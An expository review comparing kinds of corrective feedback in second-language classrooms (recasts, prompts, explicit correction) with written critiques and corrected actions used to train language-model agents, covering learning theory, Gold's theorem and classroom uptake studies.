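# Which kinds of natural-language correction teach a learner, human or model

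## What counts as a correction, and what counts as learning from it

Corrective feedback is a response to an error in something a learner has said or written. *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar* (Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, 2006) lists three things it can include, alone or together: a sign that there was an error, the correct form, and information about the type of error. Researchers on second-language learning have compared kinds of feedback for decades, in part to find out whether correction helps at all and which kind helps most. Since about 2022, researchers who train language models (the programs behind chatbots) have run similar experiments. They collect written comments on a model's mistakes, train the model on those comments, and check whether it does better.

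Both groups want to know which corrections teach enough to justify the effort of giving them. Their results are hard to compare without clear definitions, because studies use the same word for different kinds of reply and count different things as success.

### Six replies to one error

Ellis, Loewen and Erlam give "Yesterday I visit my sister" as the typical mistake of people learning the English past tense. A teacher can answer it in at least six ways. Lyster and Ranta identified these in *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997), using recordings of four classrooms near Montreal where children studied ordinary school subjects in French.

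| Reply | What the teacher might say | Does the teacher supply the right form? | Does the teacher say there was an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | "Oh, you visited your sister." | Yes | No |
| Explicit correction | "Not *visit*. You should say *visited*." | Yes | Yes |
| Clarification request | "Sorry?" | No | No |
| Repetition | "Yesterday I *visit* my sister?" | No | Only by tone of voice |
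| Elicitation | "Yesterday I …?" | No | By implication |
| Metalinguistic explanation | "You need past tense." | Usually not | Yes |

Lyster and Saito (2010), in *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA*, sort the replies by whether the teacher supplies the right form. Recasts and explicit corrections supply it. The other four are prompts, in which the teacher withholds the form and gives a clue so that the learner has to retrieve it from memory. ("Teaching prompt" is the safer term, since "prompt" also means the text a user gives a language model.) Ellis (2009), in *Corrective Feedback and Teacher Development*, combines this division with a second one, how openly the teacher signals the error, and adds a silent teaching prompt, such as pointing back over the shoulder to mean "past".

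The replies also differ in the evidence they carry. Positive evidence is an example of what is right, and negative evidence is information that something is wrong. An explicit correction carries both, while a teaching prompt carries only negative evidence. A recast carries positive evidence, but it carries negative evidence only if the learner realises the teacher meant it as a correction. Someone who hears "Oh, you visited your sister" may take it as polite interest.

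When comparing studies, it seems better to sort them first by whether the teacher supplied the correct form than by how openly the teacher signalled the error. Whether the form was supplied is nearly always clear, but openness is much harder to judge. In the experiment by Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, a learner said "they follow him" and the researcher replied "Followed", a recast that is fairly hard to mistake for conversation. Other researchers have had the teacher first repeat the mistake with heavy stress and then recast it with more stress. Lyster and Saito point out that a teacher can decide on the spot whether to withhold the form, but how explicit a reply seems depends on the setting and the listener.

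Labels also need checking, because studies use them differently. The "explicit" group in the 2006 experiment heard the rule without the right form, so Lyster and Saito count it as receiving teaching prompts. In another study they review, the explicit-correction group heard both the right form and the rule. Lyster and Ranta classify a bare "No" as metalinguistic feedback, although it names no rule. The category is most useful when limited to comments that name the broken rule, with or without the right form.

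Written corrections can also either give the answer or hint at it. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) asked annotators with teaching experience to comment on learners' sentences and label each suggestion as a direct correction ("Change 'eat' to 'ate'") or a hint ("Change 'eat' to the past tense"). They also recorded whether the error broke a general rule or was specific to one word. A hint about the past tense can help with hundreds of verbs, but a learner who writes "put down the fire" probably needs to be given the phrase "put out".

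### The same choice for a language model

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a language model works as an airline's customer-service agent. The model talks to a simulated customer, must follow a written policy, and uses software tools to read and change a database of users, flights and reservations. Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a different flight, and the agent changes the booking without checking the fare rules. The airline's policy, reprinted in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), does not allow changes to basic economy flights.

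Someone who wants to train the agent out of this can give it:

- a right/wrong verdict: "That step was a mistake."
- a corrected action: the step the agent should have taken, here refusing the change
- a critique: "I changed the flights without checking the fare, and basic economy flights cannot be changed."
- the critique followed by the corrected action

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on several of these options, using airline and retail tasks and a simulated web shop. Their critique, given alone, is close to a metalinguistic explanation. Their corrected action comes in two versions. The first keeps the mistake, adds a message flagging it, and then gives the right action, which is roughly explicit correction. The second deletes the mistake and trains the agent on the right action as if it had been the agent's first move. This version has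 no real classroom counterpart, since even a recast comes right after the learner's words and lets the learner compare the two. A bare verdict followed by another attempt is the closest to a teaching prompt.

A model's behavior depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. The context is the text the model receives as input at that moment. For the airline agent, this is the policy, the conversation so far and the results of its database searches.

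Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies an input and a target text, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce that text after that input. Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model makes attempts, a program or a judge gives each one a numerical score, the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. (*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the traditional method this way before proposing an alternative.)

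A reward can leave out a lot about how the agent behaved. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, explains that the agent earns 1 if the database ends in exactly the state that the reference actions would produce and the customer has heard every required fact, and 0 otherwise. A second model judges whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgment doesn't affect the score. So an agent that never checks fares still earns full reward whenever the ticket happens to be changeable, while a critique can point out the missing check.

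Feedback given in a model's context does not change its weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-based feedback, gives the example of telling a model that step 3 of its working contains an error. The comment redirects that attempt but leaves the model unchanged for later tasks. Similarly, an agent may behave well for the rest of a conversation after a supervisor types "check the fare first", but it will be unchanged when it serves the next customer. Developers can extend the comment's effect by saving it and pasting it into each new conversation, but to change the weights they have to train on the feedback.

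### Four outcomes that studies run together

The quickest result of a correction is repair, as when the learner answers "visited". Lyster and Ranta use "uptake" for any immediate reaction to the correction and "repair" only for uptake that corrects the error. Much uptake leaves the error uncorrected, as when the learner just says "yes", hesitates, repeats the error or makes a new one.

Repair is weak evidence of learning, because after a recast the learner can repair the error by echoing the teacher. Ellis, Loewen and Erlam treat repair as a sign that the learner noticed the form, but not as a measure of acquisition. Ellis summarises a similar argument about essays by Truscott, a critic of grammar correction, that students may remove the marked errors from the next draft and be no more accurate in a new piece of writing. The equivalent test for a model is to ask for a revised answer while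 the feedback is still in the context, and success shows that the model can use the correction under that condition.

Later performance on the same items is a stricter test of learning. Ellis, Loewen and Erlam had learners retell a story using listed verbs such as *visit*, then tested them the day after the last lesson and again 12 days later. Four of the twelve past-tense statements in the oral test used verbs from the lessons. For a model, the equivalent is rerunning its training tasks without the feedback.

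The other eight statements used new verbs, so they tested transfer, which is correct performance on items that nobody had corrected. The same article reviews an experiment on French noun suffixes in which corrected learners outperformed uncorrected ones but did not extend what they had learned to new nouns.

For a model, the test of transfer is a set of held-out tasks, which the trainers keep out of the training data. Zeng and colleagues held out 60 airline and retail tasks and ran each one 16 times with no feedback available. They also saw the two outcomes come apart. One model, which had imitated a stronger model before reinforcement learning, earned more reward on the training tasks than a model without that preparation, and did no better on the held-out ones. (Held-out airline tasks still share one policy and one set of tools, so they are more like new verbs than like a new area of grammar.)

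Restraint, the last outcome, means leaving alone the cases that the correction does not cover. After learning the past-tense *-ed* rule, a learner may start to say "Yesterday I goed" or "Did you visited her?" Other rules have limits too. English allows both "give the book to her" and "give her the book", but the second pattern does not work with every verb ("explain her the problem" is wrong). Carroll and Swain (1993), in *Explicit and Implicit Negative Feedback*, tested whether feedback could teach these limits to 100 Spanish-speaking adults. Many studies could not have detected a failure of restraint. In the oral test by Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, markers ignored errors outside the target structure, so a learner who had started adding *-ed* to the wrong words would probably have lost no marks.

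Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) built the corresponding test for models in *RLVF*. One of their sample corrections is to answer specific Python programming questions with code alone. A request for a queue in Python is in scope, and answering it with code alone counts as transfer. A question about C++ libraries is near scope, meaning that it resembles the covered cases but the model should answer it as before. A question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. Performance on the near-scope and out-of-scope questions measures restraint.

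The airline policy provides a near-scope case, since a passenger with a basic economy ticket may not change flights but may change cabin. An agent that has learned to refuse every request about basic economy would wrongly refuse the cabin change. Sometimes the rule's boundary is unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that the policy does not cover whether an agent may get around the rule by cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. Somebody has to decide what the rule covers before a case like that can be a fair test of restraint.

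Learners' scores depend on the form of the test as well as the items in it. Before any correction, the learners in the 2006 experiment scored 75% on the past tense when they judged written sentences without time pressure, but 30% when they had to repeat spoken statements in correct English. A researcher who gave only the written test would have concluded that the learners had fairly little left to learn.

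### Effect size

Studies of people usually report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. When the two groups have different spreads, Lyster and Saito use a pooled standard deviation that combines both.

In a hypothetical study, a corrected class of 20 averages 70% on a past-tense test and an uncorrected class of 20 averages 62%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each. Then *d* = (70 − 62) / 10 = 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average corrected learner scores higher than about 79% of the uncorrected class. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 8-point gap would give a *d* of 0.4.

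The value of *d* depends on which two means are compared. Suppose both classes scored 55% before the lessons. Comparing the corrected class with its own earlier score gives *d* = 1.5, nearly double the first figure. But the uncorrected class also improved, by 0.7 on the same scale, perhaps from practice or from taking the test twice. Only the comparison between groups isolates what the correction added, so Lyster and Saito calculate the two kinds of *d* separately.

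Papers on model training usually report the percentage of tasks solved, and there is no good way to convert that into a classroom *d*. Classroom studies calculate *d* by dividing by the spread among different people, but when Zeng and colleagues run a task 16 times, the variation is among attempts by a single trained model.

### Where the comparison between person and model is loose

Attention is the most obvious difference between human and model learners. Ellis, Loewen and Erlam cite evidence that human learners often fail to recognise a recast of their grammar as a correction. Supervised fine-tuning largely avoids this problem because the algorithm raises the probability of the target text whether or not anything in the model corresponds to noticing. Models are more like human learners in conversation, where they can have a correction in context and fail to act on it.

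People and models also retain corrections differently. A person remembers only part of a lesson and may forget that part, so researchers test again weeks later. A model has the exact wording of a correction while it stays in the context, but keeps nothing afterwards unless someone trains the model on it. Trained weights do not fade over a few weeks, but further training can overwrite them, so the nearest equivalent of a delayed test is a test after the model has trained on something else.

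Prior knowledge affects which corrections can work. Ellis notes that learners can correct themselves only when they already have the necessary knowledge, so a teaching prompt is little use for a form they have never met. Ellis, Loewen and Erlam chose a structure that their learners had partly mastered. The airline agent is in a somewhat similar position, since it has the whole policy in its context when it makes the mistake. Findings about partly known rules therefore seem a better guide to such an agent than findings about new ones, though no short pretest can establish everything a model has learned from its training text.

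The feedback comes from different sources. Teachers improvise in front of a class, and Ellis describes their corrections as imprecise and inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues used a model as the expert and let it see the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden instructions while it reviewed the agent's steps. It wrote each critique in the first person, as if the agent were reflecting on its own mistake. They then trained the agent to produce that critique, whereas a language learner who hears "You need past tense" only has to produce "visited".

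## How much a correction can tell a learner, in theory

Corrections can give learners information that ordinary examples leave out. In the theory of language learning, the best-known result on how much examples leave out comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper "Language Identification in the Limit".

### Learning from examples alone

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. In his model, as Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, a learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from one language. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes. A collection of languages is learnable if a single learner can succeed on every language in it, whatever the order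 of the sentences.

Some collections of languages are not learnable. One example is a set of toy languages made from "It is cold" by adding the word "very". Language 1 allows at most one "very", Language 2 at most two, and so on, and a final language allows any number. Suppose a learner gets sentences from Language 1 until it settles on Language 1, then the sentence with two until it settles on Language 2, and so on. If it moves up forever, it never settles, although the whole sequence is a fair sample of the unlimited language. If it jumps to the unlimited language at some stage and stays there, it is wrong if the speaker never goes beyond, say, five. No strategy avoids both failures. Johnson stresses that the proof covers every possible learner, including those with large memories or a built-in preference for simple rules.

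A learner who hears only correct sentences and whose guess at the language is too large never meets a counterexample, because everything it hears fits the guess. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* gives the English example of *donate*, which allows "I donated a hat to the shop" but not "I donated the shop a hat". A child who overgeneralizes by assuming that *donate* works like *give* will never hear a correct sentence that contradicts the assumption. Negative evidence, meaning examples labelled "wrong", removes this difficulty. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a method in which the learner guesses the unlimited language until a negative example appears, after which only finitely many smaller languages remain possible.

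Many readers of Gold concluded that children must either receive corrections or be born with limits on the languages they consider. Corrections seemed an unlikely explanation. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* recounts that Gold himself cited studies in which children learned mostly from positive examples and tended to ignore corrections of their grammar. Brown and Hanlon (1970) then found that parents' explicit approval and disapproval did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. Parents rarely rejected a sentence openly, and the children still learned.

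The observations turned out to be incomplete. *The Linguistic Environment, Interaction and Negative Feedback* (Yilmaz, 2016) reviews later studies in which parents recast children's errors and children learned from the recasts. Yilmaz organises the debate around four conditions set by the psychologist Steven Pinker: negative evidence must be present, useful to the child, used, and necessary. Only necessity is still in dispute. Pinker argued that parents in some cultures do not adapt their speech to infants, so those infants probably get no corrections. Matthew Saxton, who studies how children learn language, replied that the studies of those cultures do not record enough to show whether parents or older siblings corrected them.

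The theorem is also a poor model of how children learn language. Gold's learner has to arrive at exactly the right language from every possible sequence of sentences, however strange, but has no deadline. Children hear fairly normal speech, learn a language close enough to their parents', and finish in a few years (after about 4.3 million sentences, by an estimate Johnson cites). Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's, which limits what any calculator could compute but doesn't cause problems for real calculators.

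A learner can also treat the absence of a form from ordinary speech as evidence against it. If English speakers used both word orders equally often with *donate*, the chance that 20 uses in a row would all have "to" would be about one in a million. This doesn't help in Gold's worst case, where the speaker can withhold a sentence for any length of time, but it could help a real child. *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) showed that a general-purpose rule learner can acquire key pieces of natural language from fairly few example sentences.

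Language models now give the clearest evidence that a learner can learn a great deal without correction. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that they write new, grammatical text even when trained only on positive examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that for any countable collection of languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3…), a learner without feedback can eventually produce only valid new sentences, even where it cannot identify the language. Telling valid sentences from invalid ones is harder. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting a model's false outputs from positive examples alone is as hard as Gold's problem of identifying the language, and that labelled negative examples always make it possible.

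So correction does not seem necessary for producing acceptable language, but it seems more likely to matter for learning where a rule stops applying. Second-language learners may need it more than children learning their first language do. Yilmaz describes English-speaking pupils in Canadian schools that taught in French. They came to understand French about as well as native speakers but kept making errors in verb tense, prepositions and gender. Huge numbers of examples had not been enough to prevent these errors, though too little speaking practice might also explain them.

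### A calculation in bits

A learner says "I donated the shop a hat." Suppose the learner has eight rules in mind about what English allows here and considers them equally likely. Four of the rules allow the sentence. The others forbid it, for different reasons:

- *donate* never takes this word order
- this word order needs a person, not a shop, as the receiver
- *donate* needs *for* before the receiver
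- the gift needs *the* and not *a*

A bit is the information gained when the number of equally likely possibilities halves. "That's wrong" leaves the four rules on the list, so it carries 1 bit. The corrected answer, "You donated a hat to the shop", also eliminates *for* and *the*, which leaves two rules, so it carries 2 bits. A reason, "*donate* never takes that word order", leaves one rule and carries 3 bits.

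These numbers are stipulated, and a different list of rules would give different ones. If the corrected answer had fitted all four rules, it would have given the learner no more information than the verdict. But real learners can also be left unsure of the rule after a corrected answer, and that doubt affects transfer to new sentences. A learner who settles on the rule about people will repair this sentence correctly but later wrongly say "I donated the nurse a hat."

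A message can only help in this way if the learner reads it as a correction. In two studies that Yilmaz reviews, researchers asked learners what they had been thinking when they heard a recast. Learners had noticed a sign that something was wrong in 60% of grammar recasts in one study and 65% of all recasts in the other. The table uses 60% for a recast that learners usually recognise. The 20% and 90% figures are assumptions, and a message that the learner misreads counts as zero.

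| Message | Bits if read as a correction | Chance of that | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong" | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Corrected answer, openly flagged | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Reason | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Recast, usually recognised | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Recast, seldom recognised | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |

On these assumptions, a recast carries less information than a bare "wrong" if learners recognise fewer than 45% of recasts. Counting a missed recast as zero is slightly too low, since the learner has still heard a correct sentence. That sentence rules out *for* and *the*, leaving six of the eight rules. This is worth about 0.4 bits and raises the last row to about 0.7. The recast still carries less information than the verdict because the correct sentence does not rule out rules that also allow the learner's own sentence, which is also why Gold's learner gets stuck.

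Recognising a correction is also easier than working out what it was about. Yilmaz cites a study in which learners of English identified the target of feedback 13% of the time for grammar and 83% for vocabulary. For learners of Italian, the figures were 24% and 66%. Recasts of grammar may therefore give learners less information than the table suggests. Yilmaz cautions that learners may forget what they noticed or be unable to describe it, which could affect all these percentages.

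### Why one form should teach better than another

Counting bits leaves out attention, memory and practice, and those are what researchers on second-language learning mostly disagree about.

Richard Schmidt's noticing hypothesis holds that learners begin to acquire a form only if it occurs in speech they understand and they consciously notice it. Schmidt uses "noticing" to mean registering the words themselves, as distinct from comparing examples or thinking about the rule. The hypothesis predicts that a correction will be more effective if it is stressed, brief or openly marked as a correction, and that a recast will teach nothing if the learner doesn't notice its form. It gives no particular reason to prefer an explanation to a well-stressed example.

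Michael Long first argued that conversation helps learners because speakers adjust what they say until the learner understands. By 1996 he held that understanding is necessary but not sufficient for learning some features of a language, and that something must also draw the learner's attention to them. In his view, a recast can do this without changing the subject. The learner has just tried to say something, so the meaning is already clear, and they hear the teacher's version while their own is fresh. If Long is right, recasts should teach at least as well as corrections that interrupt, and should work for forms the learner has never got right. But Lyster and Saito point out that students in a history or science class cannot easily tell whether the teacher is responding to their grammar or their facts.

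According to Saxton's direct contrast hypothesis, developed for young children, when an adult's correct form comes straight after a child's error, the contrast gives the child a reason to reject the wrong form, even if the adult shows no disapproval. The hypothesis predicts that the same correct sentence will teach more right after an error than at any other time. In an early experiment, five-year-olds did learn invented irregular past tenses better when the correct form immediately followed their error. Explicit correction should work too, since it also puts the two forms together. A teaching prompt creates a contrast only if the learner then finds the right form.

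The skill-practice account holds that speaking a language is like other skills, in that slow, effortful use of a rule becomes automatic with practice. Lyster and Saito explain that its supporters favour prompts because retrieving a form in the middle of a real exchange is practice, and a recast makes that retrieval unnecessary. On this account, a prompt can be worth more than the information it carries, because the learner gains fluency with a rule they already partly know. Prompts should therefore beat recasts for half-known forms, especially in tests of free speech, but do little for new ones. Long objected that the main goal is to acquire new knowledge, not to speed up access to the old. Lyster replied that teachers cannot keep presenting new material without giving students time to consolidate it.

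Several of these accounts could be true together. Noticing and contrast are compatible, since a contrast may be what makes a learner notice. The accounts conflict over a form that the learner half knows, where the skill-practice account favours withholding the answer and Long's and Saxton's accounts favour supplying it. All of them give the teacher a reason to supply a completely new form.

### A formal result for machine learners

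*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly picks an action and learns only from text comments about it. Each action also has a reward, but the agent never sees it. The paper measures failure by regret, the total reward the agent has lost by not choosing the best action every time.

The agent works by elimination, much like the learner with eight rules. It considers many hypotheses, each a written description of the problem that determines the reward and feedback for every action. After each comment, a hypothesis verifier checks which hypotheses the comment contradicts. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and reads "match", the verifier rules out only the probability of 0. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails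 could give the agent more information than the one bit in a win or a loss.

How fast the agent can learn depends on what Xu and colleagues call the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, at each step, two hypotheses can both fit the comments on all the earlier actions and still disagree clearly about the reward of the next one. A low dimension means that a few comments give the agent most of the information it needs, while comments made of random text make the dimension infinite.

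In the main example, the agent looks for a hidden solution with *L* steps, choosing each step from a fixed set of *S* options. The last column shows the case of 5 steps and 10 options as an illustration, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Growth of the dimension | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S* to the power *L* | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 50 |
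| The right version of the first wrong step | *L* | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

With only a verdict on the whole, the agent may have to try every combination. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can fix one step at a time, with at most ten options to try for each. The advantage is exponential because each additional step multiplies the work by ten when the agent gets only verdicts, but adds only about ten tries when it is told where it went wrong. This depends on the agent being able to solve the steps separately. Xu and colleagues also prove a more general but weaker result. If the comments let the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that differ in reward, learning from them is, on this measure, no harder than learning from the reward itself.

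In this table, supplying the answer beats "explanation", the opposite of the order in the bits calculation. But Xu and colleagues use "explanation" differently here, to mean feedback that gives the position of the mistake without the reason it is wrong. The agent also has only one problem to solve, so it is finished once it copies the full solution, whereas a language learner still has to say other sentences.

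The paper's algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any surviving hypothesis. Over *T* attempts, its regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than *T* to the power 3/4 times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 16 times as many attempts, the bound on total regret rises about eightfold, so the bound on the average loss per attempt halves.

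The guarantee needs three assumptions, and none of them is safe for a real language model.

**The theory assumes that the agent can work out the reward of an action under any hypothesis, and that the true hypothesis is among those it considers.** An airline agent with the fare policy in its context probably comes close to meeting this assumption on simple requests. In the practical version of HELiX, a language model proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions. Xu and colleagues say that models may not score fairly, and that the evidence on whether they propose plausible hypotheses is mixed. The practical version did beat ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, but that result supports the method more than the assumption.

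**The agent can tell which hypotheses a comment contradicts.** This is the machine version of recognising a recast. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* that models often struggle to learn from corrections in conversation, but that training helps. They had a student model solve mathematics problems in dialogue with a teacher model that had access to the answer, and rewarded the student for reaching it. The student then made better use of feedback on programming problems too. It seems better to treat interpreting feedback as a skill that varies between models than to assume it.

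**The feedback is unbiased.** On average, the true hypothesis must fit the comments at least as well as any other. The teacher can make occasional mistakes without breaking this condition, as long as they don't consistently favor a wrong hypothesis. Suppose a supervisor says "economy tickets can't be changed" every time the airline agent wrongly changes a *basic* economy ticket. The comments then fit a ban on all economy changes better than they fit the real policy, so even an agent that reasons perfectly will rule out the real policy and conclude that no economy ticket can be changed.

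Even where all its assumptions hold, the theory covers only a model that reads comments in its context. It gives no guarantee about fine-tuning, which does not keep a list of surviving hypotheses. A high transfer eluder dimension also does not prove that a task is hard. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the dimension is infinite because the rewards are arbitrary, but HELiX solves the problem in one step because the feedback names the best action.

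## What teachers and learners do in recorded lessons

The theories disagree partly about what learners do in the few seconds after a correction. To find out, researchers have recorded ordinary lessons, transcribed them and classified every error, correction and response.

Lyster and Ranta analysed 18.3 hours of recorded lessons from the four French immersion classrooms where they identified the six kinds of reply. The children were in Grades 4 and 5, and the lessons covered science, social studies, mathematics and French. The analysis left out formal grammar lessons. The teachers knew that the researchers were studying classroom conversation, but not that they were interested in correction.

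The children spoke 3,268 times. About a third of these turns (1,104) contained an error, an unrequested use of the child's first language, or a failed attempt at repair. The teachers corrected 62% of these faulty turns. The children responded to 55% of the corrections and repaired the error after 27% of all corrections, so 17% of the faulty turns ended in repair.

| Reply | Share of all corrections | Led to uptake | Led to repair |
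|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 55% | 31% | 18% |
| Elicitation | 14% | 100% | 46% |
| Clarification request | 11% | 88% | 27% |
| Metalinguistic feedback | 8% | 86% | 45% |
| Explicit correction | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| Repetition | 5% | 78% | 31% |

Part of this pattern arises because an elicitation calls for an answer and a recast doesn't, so a student can stay silent after a recast without ignoring the teacher. Lyster and Ranta also counted a mistake as repaired when a classmate supplied the right form, so the 46% for elicitation overstates how often the student who made the mistake could fix it.

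Recasts still produced more repairs than any other reply (66 of 184), because the teachers used so many of them. In the most successful corrections, teachers repeated the error and then added a clue, a question or the right form. They did this only 52 times, but 54% of these corrections led to repair, according to *The classroom and immersion pedagogy* (Lyster, 1997), a talk on the same lessons.

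### Why so many recasts went unanswered

Students often had no chance to respond. When a correction got no response, the teacher carried on with the lesson 75% of the time. Recasts made up 260 of the roughly 310 unanswered corrections, so even if the teacher moved on after all of the other 50, the teacher must also have moved on after about 180 recasts. That leaves fewer than 200 recasts that students could have answered, and they answered 115, or at least about 60%. The 31% response rate for all recasts therefore seems to reflect the teachers' habits as much as the students' attention, although some teachers may have paused first and continued only because nobody spoke.

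Students also had little reason to respond to recasts. Lyster and Mori (2006), in *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance*, point out that a recast both starts and finishes the repair, so repeating it adds nothing to the conversation. In their example, a student describing a holiday used the wrong auxiliary verb to say that a grandmother had never been to the Montreal Biodome. The teacher recast the sentence, but the student went straight on to the next outing and made a similar mistake with the same verb. This time the teacher just asked what the place was.

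Another problem is that recasts sound like approval. Teachers often repeat a correct answer so that the rest of the class hears it. Lyster (1998), in *Recasts, Repetition, and Ambiguity in L2 Classroom Discourse*, compared the recasts in these lessons with such repetitions and found that teachers used both for the same purposes and in the same proportions. According to the earlier talk, teachers recast 11% of all student turns and repeated 19% without correcting anything. They added praise like "très bien" or a word like "oui" about a quarter of the time, whether they were recasting an error, repeating a student's words, or ignoring an error and moving on. Students therefore could not tell from these words whether their grammar was correct.

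But the students were not completely confused, since they responded to 31% of recasts and only 5% of plain repetitions. Lyster suggests that teachers may wait longer after a recast, or look at the student in a way that invites an answer, which audio recordings cannot show. A later experiment gives little support to the idea about looks. Carpenter and colleagues (2006), as described in Burrill's review *How Useful are Recasts?*, showed 34 advanced learners video clips of teachers' replies and asked what each teacher was doing. Only one of the learners' 252 comments mentioned a teacher's facial expression. Learners identified recasts more often when the clip included the original mistake, which fits Saxton's view that the contrast between the mistaken and corrected forms is what matters.

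### What learners say they noticed

In *How Do Learners Perceive Interactional Feedback?* (Mackey, Gass and McDonough, 2000), ten adults learning English and seven learning Italian each spent 15 to 20 minutes with an interviewer finding the differences between two pictures. The interviewer corrected some of the learners' errors with recasts and requests for clarification. Immediately afterwards, each learner watched a video of the conversation. A researcher paused it after each correction and asked what the learner had been thinking at the time.

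The table shows how often learners correctly identified what a correction was about. (The figures for grammar and vocabulary are the ones that Yilmaz cites.)

| Type of error | Learners of English | Learners of Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 13% of 53 corrections | 24% of 25 |
| Pronunciation | 60% of 47 | 21% of 14 |
| Vocabulary | 83% of 12 | 66% of 38 |

Learners of English most often took a correction of their grammar as a comment on their meaning. One learner said "It have mixed colors", and the interviewer answered "It has mixed colors." The learner later recalled thinking nothing in particular, because "she just repeat what I said". Any extra difficulty in talking about grammar, compared with vocabulary, probably doesn't explain the result, because the learners of Italian commented in English, their native language, and rarely mentioned grammar either.

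Mackey and colleagues suggest that learners missed the grammar corrections because the errors, such as a missing plural *-s*, did not stop anyone understanding what they said. The kind of correction could also explain this, since the interviewers corrected almost all the English grammar errors with recasts and most of the pronunciation errors by asking what the learner meant. The type of error seems to matter even when the kind of correction stays the same. Burrill reports that in Kim and Han's (2007) study of Korean classes for adults learning English, learners were best at recognising recasts of pronunciation. Lyster, in *Negotiation of Form, Recasts, and Explicit Correction in Relation to Error Types*, similarly found that recasts worked well for pronunciation in the French lessons, but almost two thirds of the grammar repairs came after teaching prompts.

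The share of recasts that learners recognise as corrections varies widely. In Kim and Han's study, learners recognised 69% of the simple recasts. But in a 1995 study by Roberts, three learners of Japanese watched a video of their own lesson, and each identified fewer than half of the teacher's corrections.

### Whether other classrooms show the same pattern

Panova and Lyster (2002), in *Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom*, expected adults to respond to recasts more often than children do, because adults learn more deliberately. They analysed ten hours of lessons in one Montreal class of 25 near-beginners, most of them Haitians who spoke French. The adults responded to recasts slightly more often than the immersion children did, but they repaired fewer errors. The teacher used recasts in 55% of corrections and translated what students had said in French in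 another 22%. Only 8% of the students' errors ended in repair.

Lyster and Mori compared the original French lessons with 14.8 hours from three Japanese immersion classes in the United States, whose pupils were English-speaking children of about the same age. The next table combines the two studies, with all teaching prompts grouped together. (Lyster and Mori's totals for the French lessons differ slightly from the 1997 ones.)

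| | French immersion | Adult English class | Japanese immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasts as a share of corrections | 54% | 55% | 65% |
| Recasts that led to uptake | 32% | 40% | 72% |
| Recasts that led to repair | 19% | 13% | 50% |
| Prompts that led to uptake | 88% | 93% | 89% |
| Prompts that led to repair | 38% | 37% | 42% |

Teachers' prompts had almost the same results in all three settings, while repair after recasts ranged from 13% to 50%. In the Japanese classes, recasts led to repair as often as explicit correction did, and they accounted for 68% of all repairs. Teachers seem to prefer recasts across settings, but students fail to respond to them only in some. Lyster and Mori found similar variation in other studies, where students often repeated recasts in adult classes in New Zealand and Korea but seldom did so in Hong Kong secondary schools.

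Lyster and Mori attribute the difference mainly to other activities in the lessons. The Japanese classes spent 17% of their time repeating in chorus after the teacher, which the French classes never did. They also spent 22% on speaking as a separate activity, including reading aloud, compared with 5% in the French classes. Children used to repeating the teacher's sentences would naturally repeat a recast too. Lyster and Mori add that Japanese differs more from English than French does, and that the pupils rarely heard it outside school, so both teachers and pupils may have paid more attention to form.

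From this they develop a "counterbalance hypothesis" that corrections teach more when they draw students' attention away from the usual focus of their lessons. A teaching prompt makes students think about form in lessons that concentrate on content, while students who regularly practise accuracy can recognise a recast as a correction without losing track of the meaning.

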